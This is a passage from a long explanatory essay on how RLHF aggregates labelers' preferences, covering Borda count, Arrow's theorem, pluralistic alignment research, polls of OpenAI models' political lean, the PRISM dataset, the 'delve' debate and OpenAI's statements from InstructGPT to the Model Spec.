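Reproducing the split wouldn't help those users much, though. Suppose 70 percent of users prefer A, as the labelers did, and the model randomly answers A 70 percent of the time instead of always. Users who want B now get it 30 percent of the time, but users who want A miss it 30 percent of the time, so the share who get the answer they want falls from 70 to 58 percent. Variety is more valuable when the range of answers is itself informative. Slocum and colleagues give the example of asking how best to reduce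 income inequality, where a model that always gives the most popular answer hides that many people favor another.

They tested a training method that controls variety separately from drift. On a small open model, it produced more varied answers with less loss of quality than the usual technique of making each word choice more random. But quality began to fall as they approached an exact match with people's preferences, and the best results came from a compromise.

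### Whose judgments counted for more

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single reward model learns a weighted average of different groups' preferences. Each group's weight is its share of the feedback, which can differ from its share of the labelers. Suppose 28 of 40 labelers prefer A and 12 prefer B, but each of the 12 works longer hours and ranks three times as many outputs as each of the others. The data will then contain 36 votes for B for every 28 for A, and B will get the higher score.

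A comparison also records which output someone prefers but not by how much. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions and learns from their feedback. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to leave it out, even though this saves the majority only a little time and the other students may lose their best chance of paying for college.

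Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 80 of 100 students each lose one point of benefit from reading about the grant and the other 20 each gain 50. Mentioning the grant would do 1,000 points of good and 80 points of harm, but a majority vote would reject it by 80 to 20.

Such a minority can sometimes win because people choose less consistently when they care less. If the 80 students were so indifferent that they voted against the grant only 60 percent of the time, they would cast 48 votes against it and 32 for it. With the other 20 students' votes, the grant would win 52 to 48. But this safeguard is unreliable. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that if each person makes only one comparison, an even split could come from a population that doesn't care or from two halves that strongly want opposite things.

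More information from each person can help distinguish the two. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the kinds of people in a population. InstructGPT's labelers supplied far more than two, and they also rated each output from 1 to 7. The researchers must have recorded who ranked what, since they later divided the labelers into five groups to test the reward model. The loss did not use this information. Whether it should have is debatable, because ratings of quality are a poor measure of how much someone cares, and people use rating scales differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving extra weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

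Ouyang and colleagues recognized that the average labeler's preferences might be the wrong target. They suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, it might be better to give more weight to labelers from that group. Multiplying those labelers' part of the loss by a larger number would have been easy, but identifying them would have been harder, because the researchers knew labelers' backgrounds only from an anonymous survey. Some groups had only one or two members among the 19 who replied, so a heavier weight would have treated one or two people's opinions as those of the whole group.

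### The voting rule hidden in the loss

Combining many people's rankings into one is a problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this theory to analyze what they call hidden context, anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as a labeler's identity. They prove that a reward model trained on comparisons with hidden context ranks outputs by a voting rule called Borda count. In this setting, an output's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another output, averaged over all the other outputs.

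Suppose ten labelers rank three toasts for a colleague's retirement party. The first toast teases the colleague, the second is warm and conventional, and the third is a slightly clumsier version of the second.

| Labelers | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Teasing | Warm | Clumsy warm |
| 4 | Warm | Clumsy warm | Teasing |

Six of the ten labelers rank the teasing toast first. It beats each of the other two by 60 to 40, so its Borda count, the average of its shares, is 60 percent. The warm toast gets 40 percent against the teasing toast and 100 percent against the clumsy version of it, for an average of 70 percent. The clumsy toast averages 20 percent, so the warm toast wins.

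Minimizing the loss gives the same order, because at the minimum the scores predict each toast's actual average win rate, and a higher score always means a higher predicted average. Fitting the three scores puts the warm toast about 0.3 above the teasing one. With β at 0.02, the optimal model would favor the warm toast by a factor of about four million, although most labelers preferred the teasing one.

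This result may be reasonable, because Borda count favors answers that few people dislike, which is a sensible aim for an assistant that has no information about who is asking. The usual complaint, which Halpern and colleagues repeat, is that the method favors bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

The clumsy toast's effect on the result is harder to defend. The warm toast won only because the labelers also saw this worse version of it; otherwise, the teasing toast would have won by 60 to 40. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk for language models, which often produce several variations on one answer. Most of the outputs that InstructGPT's labelers ranked came from SFT models, so the winner could depend partly on which variations those models wrote. One proposed remedy gives less weight to outputs that closely resemble others, but someone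 must then decide what counts as a close resemblance.

Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the six who like the teasing toast falsely ranked the warm one last, the warm toast's average would fall to 40 percent and the teasing toast would win. InstructGPT's labelers probably had little reason to try this, since they were paid to follow instructions and had no obvious stake in the result. The risk is greater for a company that learns from its users' votes.

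The Borda theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each output any score. A real reward model uses the same parameters for every output, so improving one score can worsen another. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that some simplified reward models can even give the lower score to an output that everyone prefers. The proof shows that such cases exist but doesn't establish that they are common.

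### Why a better voting rule isn't a complete answer

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should choose their voting rule deliberately instead of accepting whichever one their loss function implies. They give an example in which 23 voters rank options A, B and C, and three well-known rules produce three different winners. Borda count elects C, with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, elects A, and ranked pairs elects B.

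The majority doesn't settle the matter, because it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A single score for each option can't represent these preferences, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, A must also score higher than C.

Conitzer and colleagues use a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 to explain the difficulty. The theorem is about rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking, put A above B whenever everyone does, and order A and B based only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, the only such rule is one that always copies the same person's ranking. Conitzer and colleagues note that Mishra (2023) had already applied the theorem to RLHF.

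The theorem still allows some ways of combining labelers' rankings to be better than others. Developers can give up one of Arrow's conditions, and they usually let other options affect the order of A and B. The reward model's loss already does this, which is how the clumsy toast could change the winner. But the theorem rules out defending the result as simply what the labelers wanted, because a different reasonable rule could have produced a different result from the same rankings.

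Another option is to give up the single ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without scores, to find a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average. For the 23 voters, that mixture gives B about 64 percent of the time, A 27 percent and C, the Borda winner, only 9 percent. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest choosing several answers that together represent the voters and including them all in one response, which would suit a question about abortion better than a request for a toast.

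### When one group is much larger

Chakraborty and colleagues prove what they call an impossibility result for training with a single reward model. They compare the resulting language model with one trained only on a particular group's preferences, and judge both by that group's scores. The shared model scores lower by at least an amount proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the feedback and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. The guaranteed shortfall is therefore largest for small groups with unusual preferences.

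"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result. Unsurprisingly, a shared model serves a group less well than one made for that group alone, and the theorem doesn't show whether the difference is large enough to notice. The experiments are more informative. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of labelers with different preferences, varied the groups' sizes, and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices.

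| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 2:1, the reward model was already slightly worse than a coin toss at predicting the minority's choices. A third is a large minority, so the problem doesn't only affect a few people with unusual preferences. But the researchers had instructed the simulated labelers to favor different things, whereas InstructGPT's labelers followed shared instructions. InstructGPT's reward model predicted the choices of labelers it hadn't been trained on almost as well as those of labelers it had.

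In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80 percent of the feedback favored positive film reviews and 20 percent favored short ones. The model learned to write positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. The two preferences were compatible, and a model trained with the researchers' own method wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

That method sorts labelers into groups by their choices, trains a reward model for each group, and then trains the language model to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. In a test with a larger model, GPT-4 rated the trained model's answers above the untrained model's in 57.5 percent of cases when judging by one group's preferences and 60 percent when judging by the other's. Training with a single reward model on 10:1 data gave about 55 and 45 percent. However, a small group that is hard to please can determine much of the model's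 behavior, even if its wishes are unreasonable.

### Scores for groups and individuals

Ouyang and colleagues also suggested training models that can adapt to the preferences of particular groups, so that groups with different values could use different versions. Researchers have since developed many such methods, known as pluralistic or personalized alignment. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lists several. Group Preference Optimization (GPO) adapts a model to a group, while PAL learns reward models for individuals. Variational Preference Learning (VPL) infers a person's unstated preferences from their choices. Other methods use conversation to find out what people want.

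Many of these methods assume that people differ in only a few ways, such as how much they value brevity or caution, so a few choices may be enough to estimate a new user's preferences. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) examines when the data are varied enough for this to work. When a dataset omits labelers' identities, nobody can tell which choices came from the same person. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) studies whether a model can still learn individual preferences from such data.

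The results so far are modest. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. For every question, a language model wrote one answer that met the user's personal criteria and one that avoided them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer average scores above 4 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but only the first kind did well on the personal criteria. A reward model passed if it gave the answer that met the criteria the higher score.

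| Reward model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, the best general model | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Ordinary reward model, trained for comparison | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| GPO | 58.8% | 66.5% | 67.6% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| SynthesizeMe | 60.0% | 58.3% | 62.4% |
| PAL | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |

GPO and VPL beat the ordinary reward model by 6 to 10 points on lifestyle and society but not on the arts, and PAL did no better than guessing. All of them did worse than Gemini-3-Flash. That comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers built the personalized models on a much smaller language model. The personalized models also had only one question per user, whereas some of the methods normally learn from several. The results are better evidence that personalization is difficult than that any one method failed.

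When Ma and colleagues added users' past questions to the input of general reward models, accuracy fell. It recovered, and often rose above the original level, when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of what the user probably wanted. The reward models seem to have been worse at inferring people's preferences than at applying them.

A reward model that predicted each user's preferences perfectly would still leave out the preferences of everyone else the answer affects. Suppose someone asks for a joke about an ethnic group. Ouyang and colleagues' remark about minorities suggests giving extra weight to labelers from that group, while a personalized reward model would score jokes by how funny the person asking finds them.

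## Evidence on how far the choice of labelers shapes a model

OpenAI never published a version of InstructGPT trained with a different team of labelers, so researchers can only infer how much the choice of labelers mattered. Ouyang and colleagues varied the labelers only when training reward models. The other evidence comes from opinion polls put to OpenAI's models, ratings of the same chatbots by people in many countries, and experiments on smaller models.

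### Polling the models

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models with 60 groups of Americans. It used 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, privacy, race and family life, drawn from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center conducted in the United States between 2017 and 2021. The comparison with groups was possible because Pew had recorded the respondents' age, income, religion and politics.

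They gave a model each question with lettered answers and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter as the next token. If a model gave A 60 percent and B 40 percent, they treated it like a population in which 60 percent of people chose A. They left out the option of refusing to answer, then compared the model's distribution with a group's:

score = 1 − (distance between the two distributions) / (N − 1)

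N is the number of possible answers. The distance is the average number of steps the answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the answers are "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all", in that order, and everyone in a group chooses "a great deal". A model that always chooses "a fair amount" is one step away out of a possible three, so it scores 0.67. A model that always chooses "not at all" scores 0.

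Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models, six from OpenAI and three from AI21 Labs. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and the rest were trained further to follow instructions. The researchers ran the test once with the answer choices in Pew's order and once with the order shuffled. The table shows each model's average score for liberals minus its score for conservatives, calculated from the published scores. A positive number means the model's answers were closer to those of liberals.

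| Model | Training | Gap, Pew's order | Gap, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada (OpenAI) | Base model, 350 million parameters | −0.012 | −0.018 |
| text-ada-001 (OpenAI) | Tuned on human feedback | −0.011 | −0.005 |
| davinci (OpenAI) | Base GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 0.001 | −0.009 |
| text-davinci-001 (OpenAI) | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.008 | 0.030 |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | Supervised fine-tuning of a different base model | 0.019 | 0.041 |
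| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | Improved version of text-davinci-002, trained with PPO | 0.038 | 0.047 |
| j1-grande (AI21) | Base model | −0.014 | −0.010 |
| j1-jumbo (AI21) | Base model | −0.004 | −0.014 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21) | j1-grande tuned to follow instructions | 0.008 | −0.017 |

None of these models is exactly the paper's InstructGPT. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that text-davinci-002 learned by imitating human demonstrations and highly rated model outputs, while text-davinci-003 learned from a reward model through PPO. Text-davinci-003 is therefore closest to the paper's method. But text-davinci-001 is more likely to have learned from the paper's labelers, because OpenAI said that the InstructGPT models on its API in January 2022 used the same human feedback data as the paper's models.

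OpenAI's three large tuned models were all closer to liberals than to conservatives, while the base GPT-3 was about equally close to both. Compared with the base model, the tuned models also leaned more toward richer Americans. The base model was closer to people with incomes below $30,000 (0.801) than to those with incomes of $100,000 or more (0.777), while text-davinci-003 was slightly closer to the richer group (0.708, against 0.692 for the poorer group).

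A gap of 0.038 is modest. On a question with two answers, it would mean the model's split was about 4 percentage points closer to the liberals' split than to the conservatives'. The gap could never be very large, though, because it can't exceed the difference between the two groups' own answers, which is presumably small on many of Pew's questions, such as how much exercise affects their happiness.

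Text-davinci-003 was also closer to liberals only in relative terms. Its similarity score for liberals was 0.721, compared with 0.774 for the base GPT-3, and its scores for all 60 groups were lower than the base model's. Santurkar and colleagues found that each of those groups resembled the US public more than any of the nine models did. Much of the drop probably came from the model giving over 99 percent of the probability to a single answer on most questions, including approval of Joe Biden, while real groups are divided. Reinforcement learning against a single score would be expected to concentrate answers in this way. When the researchers instead compared the model with each group's most common answer, it closely matched liberals and moderates.

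Telling a model to answer as a member of a group helped somewhat but didn't remove the differences. On 500 contentious questions, text-davinci-003 scored 0.773 when imitating liberals and 0.748 when imitating conservatives. Its answers also didn't match one group on every subject. On religion, both it and text-davinci-002 were closer to conservatives.

### From the poll back to the labelers

Santurkar and colleagues write that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models "line up with" the labelers described in the InstructGPT paper. They caution in a footnote that the results don't show that the method can recover who the labelers were, because the data and workers behind OpenAI's commercial models aren't public.

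The match is also weaker than it sounds. OpenAI didn't ask about politics, income or religion in its survey of labelers, so the results can't show whether labelers resemble the liberal, wealthy or nonreligious Americans whose opinions are close to the models'. Most respondents were under 35 and had degrees, and about half identified as Southeast Asian. If tuning had given the models the opinions typical of such people, the models' answers should have moved toward those of the corresponding groups in Pew's data. The table gives the differences between scores, with the results for shuffled answers in parentheses.

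| Difference between groups' scores | davinci | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postgraduates minus people who didn't finish high school | −0.026 (−0.026) | −0.002 (0.016) | 0.032 (0.039) |
| Ages 18–29 minus 65 and older | 0.025 (0.031) | 0.007 (0.019) | 0.002 (0.017) |
| Asian minus white | 0.008 (0.001) | 0.002 (0.016) | 0.009 (0.010) |

Only the result for education clearly fits the labelers' makeup. The tuned models moved toward highly educated Americans however the researchers ordered the answers. On age, the base model was already closer to young people, and the difference shrank after tuning, the opposite of what one would expect from a young team of labelers. Santurkar and colleagues mention the absence of older labelers when discussing the models' poor match with people over 65, but the base models, which no labeler had trained, matched them poorly too.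 The result for ethnicity depends on the order of the answers, and it would be weak evidence anyway, since Asian Americans may have little in common politically with people in Manila or Dhaka.

Even the match on education could have other causes, such as the text the models learned from before any labeler was involved. The base model behind text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 wasn't the original GPT-3, so some of the difference between them and davinci may come from different pretraining data. Comparing davinci with text-davinci-001 probably avoids this problem. In that comparison, the liberal–conservative gap rose by 0.007 with the answers in Pew's order and by 0.039, more than five times as much, with the answers shuffled.

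OpenAI's labeling instructions could have given the model a liberal lean even if none of the labelers were liberal. About a tenth of the poll questions concerned attitudes to gender. One question was whether men or women in top executive positions are better at working out compromises, or whether there is no difference. OpenAI told labelers to favor outputs that treated people with respect and to mark down bias against particular groups. A model trained on such rankings would presumably tend to answer "no difference". If liberals choose that answer more often than conservatives do, the model will look more liberal.

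Training a model to follow instructions doesn't seem to produce the liberal lean by itself. AI21's tuned model moved toward liberals in one version of the test and slightly away from them in the other. OpenAI's small tuned model, text-ada-001, stayed closer to conservatives, like its base model. Some part of how OpenAI trained its larger models probably contributed to the lean, but the two companies differed in their prompts, instructions and methods as well as their workers.

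It is also unclear how well a multiple-choice poll predicts what a model writes. InstructGPT's labelers mostly ranked stories, lists and explanations, and nobody trained the model to choose among Pew's answers. If a user asks about abortion in a conversation, a model might describe both sides or decline to take a side, but in the poll text-davinci-003 assigned only about 2 percent probability to the refusal option. Santurkar and colleagues cite other work that found a similar political lean in different settings, but they regard the question as open.

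### Asking different people about the same models

The poll compares models with Americans who had no part in training or judging them. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues instead had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. They recruited census-matched samples in the United States and Britain and ran separate studies in 33 other countries. Everyone spoke English, and the sample as a whole was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

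Participants chose their own topics, but the researchers asked them to spend some conversations on their values and others on something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message in 50 words or fewer, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". Unlike InstructGPT's labelers, the participants had no instructions defining a good answer, so their own preferences influenced the ratings more.

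The models' ranking depended partly on where the participants lived. Compared with their overall ranks, llama-7b fell seven places among participants in Asia, mistral-7b rose seven among those in Africa, and PaLM-2 fell four among those in the United States. These are large moves in a list of 21, but some of the difference between regions may be chance. The top ten models were close together, and Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people produced noticeably different rankings. Rankings also varied by topic, with Zephyr-7b doing very well on controversial subjects but not when people could ask about anything, and Claude 2 doing the reverse.

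People from different backgrounds might also seem to prefer different models only because they ask different questions. To check this, the researchers looked at cases where several people had asked essentially the same question. Seven religious and seven nonreligious participants, for example, had asked "Does God exist?" People still rated the answers differently when the question was the same.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated a small group choosing one model for everybody. They drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a national sample, had each group choose the model it rated highest on average, and measured how much the rest of the country liked it. Smaller groups were more likely to make a poor choice. InstructGPT's team of about forty falls within this range, so some of its influence on the model may have depended on which individuals OpenAI happened to hire, regardless of their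 nationality or education.

The researchers also let 100 people from a single group choose a model. In the US sample, models chosen by men alone tended to suit the population less well than models chosen by a representative group. Models chosen by 100 white people scored slightly higher on the whole population's average rating than those chosen by representative groups, but they suited nonwhite participants less well. Even the most popular model in the US sample was a participant's favorite only 45 percent of the time when shown with three others.

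Choosing among finished models is much cruder than training one. The 21 models differed in ability, style and willingness to answer, so a preference for one need not reflect a difference in values. Kirk and colleagues found that refusals lowered ratings and longer answers raised them, although these features explained only about 6 percent of the variation in scores. PRISM is good evidence that people disagree about answers, but it can't show how much of that disagreement would carry over to a model trained on their feedback.

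### Training the same model on different people's feedback

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) comes closer to the experiment that OpenAI didn't publish. The researchers fine-tuned each of seven models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on balanced sets of feedback from different demographic groups. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to score the results for toxicity and emotional awareness. The baseline was a model trained on feedback from conservative, male and Black participants.

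This design removes the biggest problem with the poll, because the base model and training method stay the same and only the people giving feedback change. Repeating the comparison on seven models also makes the result less likely to depend on one model's quirks. But the standard behind GPT-4o-mini's scores may differ from that of the people who gave the feedback. If women and men disagree about which jokes are toxic, scores from a single automatic judge can't show which model each group would prefer.

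The same project also varied the rating scale and the training algorithm, a useful precaution because a model's behavior may depend as much on how developers process feedback as on who gives it. But even a large effect of labeler choice would be hard to apply to InstructGPT, because people can be expected to differ about toxicity and emotional awareness, while most of InstructGPT's prompts made more ordinary requests.

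Researchers can't easily repeat such experiments with existing data, because they need to know who labeled it to split it by group and train a model on each part. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), which examines reward models for bias against African American Language, notes that little is public about who labeled many popular preference datasets, and names PRISM as an exception.

### Did "delve" come from African labelers?

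In 2024, several writers suggested that ChatGPT used the word "delve" unusually often because it had learned the habit from labelers in Africa. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) quotes one commentator who observed that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States. It also discusses a popular LinkedIn post by Rohit Aggarwal, a professor at the University of Utah, who assumed that a large pool of Nigerian annotators had helped refine ChatGPT and wondered whether their influence also explained its overly polite emails.

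Nigerian labelers can explain ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" only if they ranked a good share of its answers or wrote examples for it, and if they favored the word more than other labelers would have. A difference in how often Nigerians use the word doesn't establish either condition. Labelers also may not favor the words they use in their own writing when they rank answers.

There is somewhat better evidence that human feedback in general contributed. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) reports tests on Llama, Meta's family of open models, that were consistent with feedback training causing the overuse of certain words. It suggests that hurried labelers of any nationality may judge an answer by impressive-looking words because this is quicker than judging its content. The researchers also had the impression that ChatGPT and Llama overuse many of the same words, but hadn't studied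 this systematically. If the models do, the cause is unlikely to be peculiar to OpenAI's labelers, unless the two companies used similar workers.

"Delve" is one of many words that language models overuse. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) lists others from earlier research, including "commendable", "intricate", "meticulous" and "underscores". Anyone who attributes the overuse to Nigerian English would have to explain these words too.

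It may now be too late to test the idea directly. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* reports experiments in which participants seemed to treat "delve" differently from the other words, and the researchers think some of the public had already noticed its overuse. Someone who has learned to associate the word with chatbots can't judge it as a labeler would have in 2022.

No evidence links the claim to InstructGPT's labelers. Only one person in OpenAI's survey gave an African nationality, which was Zimbabwean. The survey was too small to rule out a Nigerian labeler, but it doesn't support the idea that there were many. The workers in Kenya labeled text for a toxicity detector rather than ranking answers. The claim also concerns ChatGPT, a later product whose labelers OpenAI hasn't described in similar detail.

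The story can also do some harm. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* points out that saying chatbots sound African implies that African English is legitimate only when it doesn't resemble a machine's.

### How large the effect probably is

For most of customers' requests to InstructGPT, a different team of labelers following the same instructions would probably have produced a very similar model. OpenAI's reward models were only 2.8 percentage points less accurate for labelers they hadn't learned from. PRISM's participants also largely agreed on what makes an ordinary answer good. They rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They were much more divided over whether a model should reflect their values, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

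The comparison between davinci and text-davinci-001 suggests an average shift of about 1 to 4 percentage points on a contested question with two answers. That is the combined effect of the labelers, their instructions and everything else about the additional training. The labelers' own effect was probably smaller, unless the other causes shifted answers in the opposite direction.

A small average change can still include a few large ones. Text-davinci-003 put nearly all its probability on one answer, so when the reward model scored two answers almost equally, a slight change in those scores could have reversed its choice. A different group of forty labelers might have had little effect on the model's summaries and advertisements but changed its answer to a particular question about guns from yes to no.

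## What OpenAI said it had aligned the model to, and what it did next

In the introduction to their paper, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI write that they aligned InstructGPT to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". They explain this in a section headed "Who are we aligning to?"

### The argument in the paper

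The InstructGPT paper lists three influences on a model's behavior: the underlying model and the text it learned from, the data used in further training, and the training method. The discussion that follows covers only the further training data, so the question is narrower than the heading suggests. It leaves out everyone whose writing GPT-3 had already learned from.

The labelers come first in Ouyang and colleagues' answer because they produced the demonstrations and rankings. But the labelers were doing a paid job under instructions written by the researchers, who also answered their questions about hard cases. So Ouyang and colleagues say they were also aligning the model to their own preferences and "by proxy" to OpenAI's. Customers' prompts determined the tasks, so the model was also "implicitly" aligned to what customers, and sometimes their end users, found worth using the API for.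 These customers don't represent all users of language models, let alone everyone the models affect, partly because the API's waitlist started with OpenAI employees.

The argument conflates influencing a model with having it aligned to you. InstructGPT was aligned most literally to the labelers, since the reward model learned to predict their choices. Customers supplied tasks but didn't judge the answers.

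Ouyang and colleagues claim that their technique can align a model to a specific group of people for a specific application, but they say they aren't claiming that researchers, labelers or API customers are the right source of preferences.

The evidence for that claim is incomplete. Held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's about as often as the training labelers did. This is encouraging for customers, but it slightly weakens the claim, because different groups can all prefer a model that doesn't fit any one of them in particular.

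The researchers also assert that nobody can train a system that is aligned to everyone's preferences at once, or whose tradeoffs everyone would endorse. They offer no proof, although the formal limits on combining rankings lend the claim some support. For a single model that treats everyone alike, the claim about preferences is hard to dispute, since two people can want opposite answers to the same prompt. Letting more people take part wouldn't change that. Personalized models might, but they still wouldn't win everyone's endorsement, because people also care what other people's models do. Someone whose own assistant never writes insults may still object to a neighbor's assistant writing them.

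The researchers nevertheless propose models that can be adapted to groups with different values. They acknowledge that such models could still affect the rest of society. Someone would also have to decide which groups to represent and how people could opt out of a process that might harm them, but the researchers don't propose who should make those decisions.

### How the wording changed with the audience

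| Text | Wording about whom the model is aligned to |
|---|---|
| Abstract of the paper | GPT-3 and similar models "are not aligned with their users"; the new method aligns models with "user intent" |
| OpenAI's announcement, January 2022 | The same complaint about users near the top; further down, the preferences of "our labelers" and "us researchers", with some influence from customers and OpenAI's API policies |
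| "Who are we aligning to?" | Labelers, researchers and through them OpenAI, and customers, with no claim that these are the right people |
| NeurIPS version | The same complaint in the abstract and the same caveat in the introduction; the full discussion is in an appendix |

The researchers aimed to follow users' intent, but they measured success mainly by what labelers preferred. The abstract doesn't mention that the two could differ, so someone who read only the abstract would reasonably conclude that users had set the standard.

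The announcement, signed by team leads Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike, is in some ways blunter than the paper. It says that InstructGPT is "biased towards the cultural values of English-speaking people", while the paper notes only that the labelers mostly spoke English and that nearly all the instructions were in English. The paper says that researchers "may want" to give more weight to labelers from a minority group when a text affects that group, and the announcement says that the group's preferences should count for more. The announcement also calls for "responsible, inclusive processes" for making such decisions. But it leaves out how often labelers disagreed, that OpenAI employees were at the head of the waitlist, and that the labelers, researchers and customers might be the wrong people to ask.

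Ouyang and colleagues probably moved the discussion to an appendix in the NeurIPS version because conference papers have a page limit, but the move made the answer easier to miss. In the main text, they call the question of who the models are aligned to "extremely important", then refer readers to the appendix. The new abstract also replaces "the OpenAI API" with "a language model API", so it no longer identifies whose customers wrote the prompts.

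### Promises of a public say

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made the question much more public as users shared answers they considered politically biased or offensive. OpenAI responded in February 2023 with *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, which describes a process much like InstructGPT's. Labelers, whom it calls reviewers, rated outputs according to the company's guidelines and met with its staff every week.

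The labelers' official role had changed, however. In the InstructGPT paper, the researchers had aligned the model partly to the labelers' preferences. In the 2023 post, OpenAI says that under its guidelines, reviewers should not favor any political group, and that any bias that emerges anyway is a bug. A labeler's own politics had become a possible source of error, judged against the company's rule. OpenAI published its guidelines on political and controversial topics and said it was working to share aggregated demographic information about its reviewers. More than two years later, Chalkidis could find nothing about how OpenAI chose labelers for its newer models.

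OpenAI also made two promises that would shift influence away from both labelers and researchers. Individual users would be able to customize ChatGPT's values within limits, much as the paper had proposed for groups. The public would also have a say in those limits and in the model's default behavior. OpenAI wrote that making all these decisions alone would break its charter's commitment to avoid undue concentration of power. It also warned that too much customization could lead a model to mindlessly amplify its user's existing beliefs.

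In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments with democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI didn't have to adopt any of the results, so the grants didn't directly change anyone's influence on a model.

### The Model Spec

A year later, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's "Model Spec" aims to guide AI behavior*, it contained objectives, rules and default behaviors, and OpenAI hoped it would start a public discussion. The Model Spec mainly changed one of the influences on InstructGPT, the researchers' written rules. OpenAI had published only part of its labeling instructions in 2022, but now anyone could read what the company wanted and object to it.

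The Model Spec also ranks instructions by their source. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the February 2025 version, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's platform rules come first, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and OpenAI's guidelines, which any higher level can override. Text from other sources, such as a web page the model reads, has the least authority. Within a level, an explicit instruction takes precedence over an implicit one, and a later instruction over an earlier one.

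OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) illustrates the ranking with two requests. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the model should refuse, because a safety rule that nobody can override outranks the user. If a user asks the model to roast them, it should usually do so, because the policy against abuse is a default that ranks below the user's wishes.

InstructGPT's labelers had no such ranking. Under the Model Spec's written rules, the developer of a sarcastic chatbot like Marv would normally get the tone they asked for, even if the end user wanted a plain answer.

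The Model Spec also states the company's own interests more openly. The paper mentioned OpenAI as a target of alignment only by proxy. The Model Spec's preamble lists three goals: to empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to "maintain OpenAI's license to operate". The third is an understandable goal for a company, but it belongs to OpenAI rather than to the people using the model.

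OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. It argues that if it trained them to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality for everyone. That is a sensible reason for restraint, but OpenAI still makes moral judgments when it chooses the model's defaults and the rules that no user can override. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model is supposed to write it without asking for an ethical justification. Many people would want the model to raise the ethics first. OpenAI accepts that what counts as "helpful and safe" depends on values, and that greater intelligence won't settle the question.

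The InstructGPT paper raises the concern that a customer might want a model to maximize the time people spend on the customer's platform. OpenAI now says it intends to optimize responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit them. This commitment addresses a similar concern, but it covers OpenAI's own aims rather than a customer's.

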